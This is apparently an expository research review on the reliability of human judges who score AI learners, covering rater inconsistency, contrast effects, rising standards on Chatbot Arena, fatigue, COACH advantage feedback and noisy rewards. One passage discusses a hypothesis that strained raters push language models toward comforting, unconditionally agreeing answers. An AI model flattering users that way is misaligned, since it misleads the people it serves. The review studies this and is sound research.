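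It would be easy to conclude from the table that 57 per cent of scores have no opinion behind them. The way the researchers selected the pairs rules this out:

1. They began with 683 pairs of scores that one person had given for very similar prompts.
2. They kept the 136 pairs in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.
3. They required identical prompts, which left 135 pairs.
4. They required identical replies, which left 65.
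5. They required that the same AI model had written both replies, which left 44.

The second step excluded anyone who scored a greeting 80 both times, for example, so the percentages cover only large inconsistencies, broken down by kind. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. One person can also count several times, since three different scores for one greeting make three pairs.

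The sorting depended on the researchers' judgment. One of their criteria was whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, as expected under that criterion. They also acknowledge that a missing opinion and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

### How common is the problem?

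Across all the similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent scores for 136 of the 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 per cent). They report the same for 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The median rate for individual raters was higher in PRISM, at 56.4 per cent, and about the same in PluriHarms, at 36.7 per cent. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not confined to a few bad raters.

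Neither dataset gives a clean retest. In PRISM, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved different replies, and a better reply should get a higher score. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are in the pool, and it was 54.9 per cent in a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice. The analysis uses seven pairs of similar requests, and in four of those the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 70.8 per cent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30.

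Even those three pairs tested sensitivity to wording more than stability over time. One pair consisted of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0. But the whole group also rated the second version about 15 points lower on average. Random noise would not produce a shift like that, so many people seem to have read the second version as less dangerous.

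### Inattention, noise or no opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the simpler explanation for the greeting, that the person was not paying attention. Inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. The inconsistencies also go together with particular wording and content, which carelessness would not explain.

The first reply is partly convincing, although passing a check only shows that a person was attentive at that moment. The second is weaker because bored people are probably most careless about greetings, where nothing is at stake, so inattention could produce the same link with content. The surrounding conversation may also have differed. PRISM's scores are overall impressions formed within whole conversations, and a greeting might look worse after a good reply than after a bad one.

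Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some statistical models treat this inconsistency as ordinary noise, with separate terms for each rater and each item. They object that one noise term cannot distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. They also cite the one-sided shift in average ratings described earlier, which arose because the less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm scores.

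That lean is weaker evidence than it seems, because it does not come from raters scoring the same item more than once. In this analysis, a rater counted as inconsistent if their scores within one theme, such as self-harm, varied a lot compared with a random selection of their scores. A rater who carefully separated mild requests from severe ones on the same theme would also look inconsistent.

The size of the rates does not show that raters lacked a clear basis for their scores either. Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of a rater's score differences. If such differences follow a normal distribution, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation whatever their cause. On a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold would be 1.5 points. The crowdworkers who watched the robot changed 41.8 per cent of their scores by two points or more,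 even though they could all see whether the arm was getting closer to the button.

The greeting is still a convincing example of a score that does not reflect a settled opinion, but the data do not show how often this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues call that an open question.

The difficulty for the robot's judge more likely lies somewhere in between. A person can be certain that a clip is poor but unsure whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. They can also believe that one clip is better than another without any idea of how many points better. They then partly improvise the number, although they have a real opinion behind it. This would explain why the crowdworkers repeated good and bad labels far more often than exact scores, but so would the fact that two options leave less room for change than eleven.

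### Which tasks and formats give steady judges

| Task | People | Gap | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin grammar (Pizzorno) | 1 | Weeks or months | Over 99% the same |
| Annoying or legitimate phrases (Zamaraeva and colleagues) | 2 | Within a batch of labelling | 76–84% the same |
| Robot movement, good or bad (Yu and colleagues) | 45 | About 15 minutes | 76.3% the same |
| Choice between two AI answers (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 10 | Three days | 68.0% the same |
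| Robot movement, 0 to 10 (Yu and colleagues) | 45 | About 15 minutes | 25.2% the same, 77.7% within two points |
| Research idea, 0 to 10 (Zhang and colleagues) | 63 | Median of 23 days | ICC 0.59 |
| Where episodes begin in a myth (Shvets) | 1 | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa 0.47–0.73 |
| Function of an episode (Shvets) | 1 | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 |

The measures differ too much for a strict ranking, but a short gap between judgements clearly does not guarantee consistency. Pizzorno was far more consistent after months than the crowdworkers were after 15 minutes. People seem most consistent when they apply a written rule to something they can point to, and least consistent when they have to interpret meaning. Shvets's expert is the best evidence for this, because one person was more consistent at the first kind of task than the second on the same texts. Repeating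 the comparison with more people would be useful.

For the robot arm, this is a reason to ask the judge whether the gripper touched the button, with a rule for glancing contact, rather than how skilful the movement was. However, a rule covers only what its author thought of. If a human judge is needed because nobody can write down what good behaviour looks like, some inconsistency is unavoidable.

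Coarser answers are easier to repeat, as the two groups of crowdworkers show, partly because fewer options make it more likely that two answers match by chance. But coarser answers also carry less detail. A judge who can only answer good or bad cannot tell the learner that a near miss was better than a hopeless attempt. Asking how strongly the judge feels may be an easy way to find unreliable answers, if a larger study confirms the difference between slight and strong preferences.

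These experiments don't show whether judges are more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Consistency was lower for comparisons (68.0 per cent) than for good and bad labels (76.3 per cent), but choosing between two personalised answers is a matter of taste, the gap between judgements was three days, and the judges were different people. A fair test would have the same judges rate the same clips in both formats, then repeat all their ratings.

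Nearly all of the evidence also comes from just two sessions per judge, while the robot's judge has twenty. Shvets had three rounds, with one reader. Suppose a judge's severity changes by half a point between the first session and the second. It may be varying around a fixed level, in which case session 20 will typically be no further from session 1 than session 2 was. Or each session may add a random step to the last, with a standard deviation of half a point, in which case the typical gap after nineteen steps would be about 2.2 points. Two sessions are not enough to distinguish these cases, and none of these researchers followed a judge through a long series of sessions in which the behaviour itself was improving.

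## Why the same judge's scores change

A judge who gives a clip a 6 in session 4 and a 4 in session 15 may have just watched a better clip, come to expect more of the arm, grown tired, or learned to see faults they used to miss. They may also have lowered the score on purpose, because they no longer see a need to reward something the arm can already do. These causes affect different terms of the measurement model, and some keep shifting scores in the same direction as long as the arm improves.

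### The clip that came before

People judge things partly by comparing them with what they have just seen. In a contrast effect, judgment shifts away from the previous item, so an average performance looks better after a terrible one and worse after a brilliant one.

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested this on learners that play Atari video games. They ran six trials, each with 150 different crowdworkers. Each person watched two videos, each showing one complete game with the score hidden, and rated the player in each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). In the three main trials, on Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, the second video always showed a middling player, which scored about half the maximum that the best learner of its kind could reach. The first video showed a weak player (10 per cent of that maximum), a strong one (100 per cent)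 or, for the comparison group, another middling one.

In all three games, people rated the middling player higher after seeing a weak player and lower after seeing a strong one. Based on the test statistics, a random person who saw the weak player first would give the middling player a higher rating than a random person from the comparison group 66 to 69 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A random person who saw the strong player first would give the lower rating 63 to 66 per cent of the time. With no contrast effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

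Order may have affected the comparison, because the comparison group's benchmark was its rating of the first video, while the other two groups rated the middling player second. But a simple order effect would have shifted both of those groups' ratings in the same direction, and they shifted in opposite directions.

Ramesh and colleagues also varied how far the middling player in Pong had got in its training.

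| Player taken from | Rated higher after a weak player | Rated lower after a strong player |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of training | 66% | 66% |
| 60% of training | 63% | 64% |
| 80% of training | 56% | 55% |

At 80 per cent of training, the differences between the groups were no longer significant (p = 0.24). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that people could hardly tell the player at this stage from the strong one. That may explain the right-hand column but not the left, because this player now differed from the weak one more than at any earlier stage. Perhaps people are less unsure how to score a player when it plays well.

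Research on examination marking supports that guess. Meadows and Billington's review of this research describes experiments in which contrast affected the marks of average essays more than those of good or poor ones. It also reports that contrast persisted when researchers warned markers about it and when they gave markers model essays for comparison. In another experiment, reading just two pieces of contrasting work changed the mark for the next.

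In the measurement model, contrast acts like a severity that changes from clip to clip. Suppose the judge subtracts 0.2 points for every point by which the previous clip was better, and adds 0.2 for every point by which it was worse. A clip of quality 5 then gets 5.6 after a clip of quality 2, and 4.4 after one of quality 8. These errors largely cancel and look like occasion noise if the clips come in random order, but if the system always shows each session's clips from worst to best, nearly every clip gets too high a score.

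### A standard that rises with the learner

Contrast with the previous clip fades as soon as another clip replaces it. Scores change more slowly if the judge compares each clip with everything they have seen so far. According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, people judge against a reference that pools their experience, so the reference rises as their experience gets better.

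Suppose the quality of the arm's typical clip rises steadily from 1 in the first session to 9 in the twentieth. The judge scores each clip as 5 plus the clip's quality minus the judge's current standard. The table compares a judge whose standard is the average quality of all earlier sessions with one who remembers only the previous session.

| | Session 2 | Session 10 | Session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
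| One clip of quality 5, long memory | 9.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| One clip of quality 5, short memory | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Typical clip of the session, long memory | 5.4 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Typical clip of the session, short memory | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Both judges give the same clip lower scores as training goes on. The scores from the judge with the long memory still show that the arm is improving, but those from the judge with the short memory show no improvement, even though that judge ranks the clips within each session perfectly.

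Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that judges come to expect more, and people's votes on language models now provide large-scale evidence of this. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or both being bad. The analysis covers only models that developers had published as fixed versions, which never changed. It includes 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

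For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4 per cent of all votes at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. On this measure, they resembled the judge with the short memory, whose scores stay level while the learner improves.

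### Did the voters change?

A change in who voted could produce the same trend if early visitors were enthusiasts and later ones were sceptics, so Chen and colleagues used voter identifiers to follow individuals.

| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 points |
| Same voter identifier over time | 1.90 points |
| Same identifier judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
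| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

People became harsher as they used the site, and later newcomers were harsher on arrival than earlier ones. The third figure is the least precise, with a standard error of 0.68, because only 1,292 identifiers had repeat judgments of the same pair more than a month apart.

The choice between two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share did fall by up to 9.4 points in the first months after the data begin in May 2023, though there were few votes then. So the evidence for a stable ranking covers only about seven months of the data.

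Chen and colleagues checked three other explanations for the trend. It was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single question and answer, where it should have shrunk if people had started to ask harder questions. The rise was 1.16 points for models with a steady answer length, which would probably have changed if companies had quietly altered the models. The trend also continued between changes to the website, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the researchers divided the period, so those changes don't explain it.

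The main weakness is that voters wrote their own prompts. The public record labels each prompt's difficulty and subject but omits its text, so nobody can check whether a voter judged the same answer to the same question more harshly over time. A voter whose questions got harder in ways the labels miss would look the same as one whose standards rose. In the closest test, which used prompts that recurred often, the rise was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, so it could be chance.

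The identifiers are also imperfect because they come from network addresses. Several people in one office may share an identifier, and one person may have several. Some of the change "within a voter" could therefore come from different people voting under the same identifier. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the trend is so similar in every comparison.

The votes can't show why people became harsher. Voters may have raised their threshold for an acceptable answer, or kept the same threshold and noticed more faults. The record also doesn't show which other AI systems a voter had used. The models on the site improved almost linearly, so anything else that grew over those months would fit the trend equally well.

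In the measurement model, severity is the amount the judge adds to every score. When the judge's standard rises, severity falls and every clip gets fewer points, but the order of clips the judge sees together hardly changes. The Arena drift was largely common to all the models, so researchers can use verdicts on some unchanged models to correct verdicts on others.

### Does one strong performance make a judge harsher?

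Ramesh and colleagues found that a single strong performance lowered the next rating. Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect on Chatbot Arena and did not find it. The website assigns the models each visitor sees, so the strength of the models in a person's previous vote is close to random. When the better model in the previous vote was 100 rating points stronger, "both are bad" votes fell by 0.11 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. When each identifier's votes were compared only with each other, the fall was 0.25 points, so people were, if anything, slightly milder after seeing a stronger model.

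The Arena estimate is precise, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of less than 0.1. One strong model therefore can't have changed the scores nearly as much as the passing of a month did.

The two results are compatible because the situations differ. Ramesh's participants had seen only one other player, which was either far better or far worse. On the Arena, a gap of 100 rating points means the stronger model is expected to score just 64 per cent. Two games of Pong are also easier to compare than a poem and a piece of computer code. An Arena voter may also have cast their previous vote some time earlier.

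Like Ramesh's participants, the robot's judge sees the same task in every clip, with each clip following straight after the last. The judge has also seen hundreds of clips, and so is experienced, like a regular Arena voter. It is not clear that experience reduces contrast. Meadows and Billington describe one set of experiments in which contrast faded after markers had read a number of essays, and another in which it was just as strong late in the series. It is reasonable to expect some contrast from clip to clip, especially in early sessions, along with a slow rise in the judge's standard.

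### Settling in

A judge's scoring also changes during a single sitting. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) is about judges who score performances one after another, as in figure skating, without knowing what is still to come. Such judges tend to be cautious at first, because if they give the first skater a 10, they can't score a better one any higher.

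This caution is reasonable if the judge wants each score to show where a performance stands among all of them. Suppose the performances come in random order and the judge knows nothing else about them. If the current one ranks *r*th from the bottom among the *t* seen so far, the best estimate of its place in the whole field is *r*/(*t* + 1). On a scale from 0 to 10:

- The first clip gets 5, however good it is.
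- The better of the first two gets 6.7, and the worse gets 3.3.
- The best of the first nineteen gets 9.5, and the worst gets 0.5.

The judge follows one rule throughout, but their scores spread out as they see more behaviour, which the measurement model represents as a rise in scale use. An old study of university examinations, described in Meadows and Billington's review, found a similar pattern. Examiners marked the papers in alphabetical order, and students in the second half of the alphabet got slightly more of the very high and very low grades. The original researchers could not tell whether growing confidence or tiredness caused this.

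Wang and Pananjady point out that even experts have to learn the range again when the quality of the candidates changes, which happens all the time while a robot arm is learning. When the arm first touches the button, for example, the judge has no other touches to compare it with. An experienced judge should still need less time than a new one to learn the range.

### Tiredness and boredom

Tiredness could make scores less precise, more severe, or both. The best evidence on precision comes from the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) had 72 raters score about 14,000 recordings under four work schedules. They could measure accuracy using the 5,446 recordings that already had an agreed correct score. Raters who worked shorter shifts or shorter sessions were more accurate and more consistent on average.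 The researchers found that a six-hour day divided into three two-hour sessions worked best, though accuracy was high overall.

Some people become much less accurate within one sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines people who had sorted small pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". It identifies nine who passed the attention checks but were over 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. These nine were chosen for their decline, so the result shows that large declines happen, not that they are common.

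The largest body of data on severity comes from Canvas, software that universities use for marking. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found that work marked later in a sequence got lower scores and less polite comments. Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, so students with names late in the alphabet did worse. When some graders worked from Z to A, students with names early in the alphabet did worse instead. This is good evidence that the difference comes from the order of marking rather than anything about the students.

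Pei and colleagues also found that students complained more about work marked later, and concluded that the quality of marking declines. That is plausible, but students may also have complained more because their marks were lower. The effect on scores is small. Fox 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between students with surnames early and late in the alphabet, equivalent to 0.06 points on the robot judge's scale.

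Boredom may be one reason a judge's scores change. In *Off the mark*, 100 graduates marked essays and reported how bored they were after each one. Their boredom rose over time, and the paper links it to lower marks. But *Examiner fatigue in communication skills objective structured clinical examinations* compared 24 successive time slots in an examination for medical students and found no significant link between a student's slot and their performance.

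Scoring probably won't tire the robot's judge much, because twenty short clips take a few minutes, whereas the TOEFL raters worked for hours. The judge may still arrive tired from other work. If that happens on unpredictable days, it adds noise and occasional shifts in severity, but no steady drift.

### From one day to the next

Examination boards care a great deal about whether an examiner who is strict on Monday will be strict on Friday. Meadows and Billington reviewed studies of this question and called the evidence contradictory.

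Several studies found real changes in how judges score over time. Sixteen examiners marked writing over seven days, and ten were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Over a month of judging school drama, enthusiasts changed nearly twice as much as experts, and novices nearly twice as much as enthusiasts. In California, readers unknowingly rescored two essays after a year, using a six-point scale. They gave the same score 20 per cent of the time, came within one point 58 per cent of the time and within two points 83 per cent of the time. Random scoring would give 17, 44 and 67 per cent. This may be an extreme case, because the readers rescored only two essays.

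Other studies found little change. In one, judges kept their personal level of leniency across ten years of examinations, despite retraining before each session. Two studies of English school examinations found no changes, or only minor ones, during a marking period.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that some examinations have detailed mark schemes and meetings to agree on standards, while others leave more to the examiner. Scoring a robot arm from 0 to 10 without a rubric is more like marking the second kind. Experience may matter too, judging by the drama study, and most people who train a robot are novices.

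Feedback may also change a judge's scores. Meadows and Billington report that some examiners found to be lenient in earlier checks were severe in checks late in the marking period, or the reverse. These examiners may have overcompensated for the earlier feedback. If someone tells the robot's judge after session 8 that their scores are too high, the judge may score session 9 too low.

### Learning to see more

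Practice can change what a judge looks for without changing their average. Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators label the same dialogues for manipulation techniques before and after two weeks of work on other dialogues. The annotators applied 1,821 labels in the first round and 1,816 in the second, but on average they kept only about 65 per cent of their original labels for a given technique.

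The changes followed a pattern. Markiewicz and colleagues found that people kept labels for techniques with obvious signs, such as flattery, about three-quarters of the time. They kept the vaguer label "liking" only 41 per cent of the time, often replacing it with "labeling", a more specific technique.

In the measurement model, this kind of learning changes the stable pattern. A judge of the robot arm might at first reward any contact with the button, then notice that glancing contacts could never become a press. The judge would then score glancing contacts lower and solid ones higher, while the average score for touches stayed the same. Comparing averages would not reveal this change, so a project has to compare scores for particular kinds of clip.

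Whether such a change is an error depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure the judge's considered view, the later scores correct errors in the early ones.

### Could distress change what a judge prefers?

People who rate the output of language models sometimes have to read about violence, abuse or suicide. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional agreement over answers that move on to advice. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

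If so, strain raises the overall probability of choosing the comforting answer by *f* × δ, where *f* is the share of judgments the person makes under strain and δ is the amount by which strain raises the probability in those judgments. In one of the paper's illustrations, *f* is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so the overall probability rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not reduce this increase.

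This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The numbers are invented for illustration, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from people who compare answers. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who do related work, and general research on how mood affects judgment. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records that only the companies hold. Outsiders can test some of the other predictions on finished models, such as whether a model is warm mainly in replies to people in distress. But a company might have trained its model to behave that way on purpose, so this result would only weakly support the hypothesis.

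If this problem exists, a single judge would be more exposed to it than a large team, because one person's bad month could cover a whole training run. Clips of a robot arm are unlikely to cause the problem.

### Praise for getting better

The causes described so far are influences on the judge other than the clip. But a judge may also score the same behaviour lower over time because people who train a learner are also teaching it, and good teachers eventually stop praising a pupil for the same thing.

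Ramesh and colleagues recount early work on learning from human rewards in which people's rewards changed over time. Users of Cobot, a software character in an online community, gave it exponentially less reward as it improved. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people teaching a simulated learner changed how they rewarded it as they formed an idea of how it worked. Some people used rewards to guide what the learner would do next rather than to rate what it had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that such feedback is better understood as advice.

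The teachers could also have given fewer rewards because they got tired. To rule this out, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After every step, people moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

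The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so everyone scored the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
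| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Tiredness can't explain this, because there were only three rounds and everyone had done the same amount of work. However, each person trained only one dog, so the experiment shows how judges with different histories differ, not how one judge changes over time.

A contrast effect would produce much the same result, and Ramesh and colleagues offer contrast as a single explanation for such findings. But a teacher compares the step with what this learner usually does, while a judge influenced by contrast compares it with whatever they saw last, even if that was another learner. Ramesh's own experiment therefore supports contrast, unless participants thought both videos showed the same player. The dog experiment fits either explanation, because the dog's usual behaviour was also the last thing people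 had seen. Both may well influence the same judge.

### COACH: reading a score as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method around the teacher's point of view. They call it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It assumes that feedback measures how much better an action is than what the learner would normally do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if the policy also chooses the action in *s*, so it is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. The advantage, A, is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s).

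Suppose a robot arm's gripper is just above a button, and its next action ends the episode. Hovering is worth 2, a clumsy touch 5 and a clean press 9. These values stay fixed even when the arm changes how often it takes each action.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hovering, touching, pressing | 80%, 15%, 5% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5%, 15%, 80% |
| V, the arm's usual result | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.05 |
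| Feedback for hovering | −0.8 | −3.2 | −6.05 |
| Feedback for a clumsy touch | +2.2 | −0.2 | −3.05 |
| Feedback for a clean press | +6.2 | +3.8 | +0.95 |

Early in training, V is 0.8 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.8, so a clumsy touch earns 5 − 2.8 = +2.2. Late in training, V is 8.05, so the same touch earns 5 − 8.05 = −3.05. The judge follows the same rule throughout, and the score falls because V has risen.

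The table shows three habits of good trainers. They praise the clean press less as the arm masters it. They praise the clumsy touch while it is progress, and disapprove of it once the arm can do better. They also scale their feedback to how much better or worse the action was than usual. In the conference version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to do all of this deliberately. MacGlashan and colleagues also note that once a learner is perfect, all advantage feedback is zero or negative.

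COACH uses the feedback directly, without a reward model. After each piece of feedback *f*, it changes the settings of the policy, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Changing the settings in the direction of the gradient ∇π(a|s) makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback moves the settings in this direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way, making the action less likely. Dividing by π(a|s) compensates for the learner trying likelier actions more often. When the judge stops reacting because the arm has learned the skill, the feedback *f* is zero and the policy doesn't change.

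If the judge's feedback exactly equals the advantage, this is a standard way to improve a policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In practice, the judge can't see inside the learner and has to estimate V by watching it. A real-time version allows for reaction times of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, even though the robot made a new decision every 33 milliseconds.

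Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

People don't follow the formula exactly. The "alright" dog always took the detour, so the formula gives the first step of the detour an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest feedback for the dog that used to be good, but that dog's feedback was slightly milder than the alright dog's, a difference that was not significant. People seem to have compared the dog partly with its past and partly with the goal they had been given, and punished it for failing to improve.

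### Teaching that looks like drift

In the measurement model, −V takes the place of severity. The judge subtracts V from every score, and V grows as the arm improves. If the judge rescored the clumsy touch late in training, its score would fall by more than five points, and the fall would register as inconsistency on a retest. Every column of the table has the same order and the same gaps between scores. Mixing the columns causes trouble because it makes an early touch (+2.2) look better than a late press (+0.95).

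A judge whose standard is rising gives nearly the same scores as one who is teaching, but the scores should be used differently. If the judge's idea of a good clip has drifted, the early and late scores are on different scales, and putting them back on one scale recovers what the judge meant. A judge who is teaching uses the score to tell the arm to do something more or less often than it does now. These scores shouldn't be treated as measurements of quality, and a method such as COACH can use them as they are.

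The pattern of the scores can help show whether a teacher is adjusting to the arm's progress or has raised their general standard. V depends on the state, so a teacher who is adjusting to progress becomes stricter only about skills the arm has learned. If the arm has learned to reach the button but not to press it, this teacher will stop praising the approach but still score a weak press generously. A teacher whose general standard has risen will give both lower scores.

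A simple experiment would test this more directly. The judge would score the same old clip of a clumsy touch twice, some time apart, after being told once that it shows a beginner and once that it shows the current arm. A judge who is rating quality should give the same score both times, while one who is teaching should give a higher score when told that the clip shows a beginner.

A scale from 0 to 10 without further instructions leaves the judge free to rate either how good a clip is or whether the arm should do more of what it shows. The judge may start by rating the second, while any progress is welcome, and end by rating the first. It is easier to decide which one the scores should measure before training starts.

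## What scoring errors do to an agent that learns from the scores directly

Suppose the judge rates quality and the agent uses each score as its reward, without a reward model. A scoring error can change which policy gets the most reward, in which case more training makes the agent worse. Other errors leave the best policy unchanged and only make it harder to find.

Some algebra helps to sort the errors. Say that an episode has T scored steps, that the true rewards add up to G, and that the judge keeps the same severity c and scale use k throughout training. Without discounting, the scores in the episode add up to

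k × G + c × T + stable pattern + occasion noise

where the last two terms are also sums over the episode. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average total, so an error does no lasting harm if it leaves the policies in the same order.

### Noise costs scores

Occasion noise averages zero for every kind of behaviour, so it does not change any policy's expected total score or which policy is best. But the learner has only a limited number of scores, and the noise may not average out across them.

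Two ways of touching the button might have true scores of 6 and 5, with noise of 1.6 points in each score, about what Zhang and colleagues found for researchers scoring ideas. If the judge scores each touch once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2, or 2.26 points, so the worse touch gets the higher score about 33 per cent of the time. With sixteen scores for each touch, the error in each average falls to 0.4 points, and the worse touch gets the higher average only about 4 per cent of the time. If the true scores were half a point apart, the same accuracy would take sixty-four scores for each touch. The judge gives only twenty scores in a session, and the differences between clips shrink as the arm improves.

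With good-or-bad labels, random errors do not average zero, because an error can only lower the score of a good clip or raise the score of a bad one. Let e₊ be the chance that the judge rejects a good clip and e₋ the chance that the judge accepts a bad one. If good counts as 1 and bad as 0, good clips average 1 − e₊ and bad clips average e₋. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − e₊ − e₋. In the formula above, random errors therefore make k smaller and c positive.

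Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, show how to undo this when the error rates are known. For the crowdworkers who labelled the robot clips twice, the repeat rate implied slips of about 14 per cent in each direction. The correction replaces each "good" with

(1 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) = 0.86 / 0.72 = 1.19

and each "bad" with −e₋ / (1 − e₊ − e₋) = −0.19. A good clip now averages 0.86 × 1.19 − 0.14 × 0.19, which is 1, and a bad clip averages 0.

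The corrected rewards are right on average but vary more, so the learner needs more of them. For one standard algorithm, Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of samples needed that grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − e₊ − e₋)². This limit roughly doubles when both error rates are 14 per cent, and is 25 times as large when both are 40 per cent.

In practice the error rates are unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated noisy rewards for the same state and action. This works only if the true reward for that state and action never varies. With estimated rates, the correction raised a standard algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of rewards were wrong, and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. Some learners did better than with true rewards, and Wang and colleagues guess that the extra randomness made them explore more.

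### Training with scores to spare

The largest experiments on noisy rewards use language models that learn from automatic checkers, which mark each answer right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this from the way the training works. The model writes several answers to one question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation σ, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. If p is the share of wrong answers and η the step size, then

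dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where J is 1 − e₊ − e₋, the gap from before. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong answers eventually die out, however noisy the checker. At zero the marks are no better than coin tosses, and below zero the wrong answers take over. The crowdworkers' labels, with J at about 0.72, would be well inside the safe range.

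Scoring errors can still lower the performance a model reaches in a finite training run. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, a model trained at J = 0.3 scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on which kind of error was more common, against 20.8 with a clean checker. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports milder losses. The best unit-test reward during training was 0.892 when the checker made 5 per cent of each kind of error, 0.869 at 30 per cent and 0.781 at 50 per cent. A reward of 0.781 is roughly what the model could reach with no information about which programs were correct, so most of the benefit survived at 30 per cent. However, nearly all of these figures come from a single run each, and some of the noisier settings beat the cleanest one.

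Tolerance for noise also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for some questions. With 40 per cent reversed, one model reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent with none reversed. Another model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed.

These learners can collect many thousands of scores because a checker costs almost nothing to run. The robot arm's judge stops after 400, so slower learning is likely to leave the arm with a worse final policy.

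### A bonus for every step

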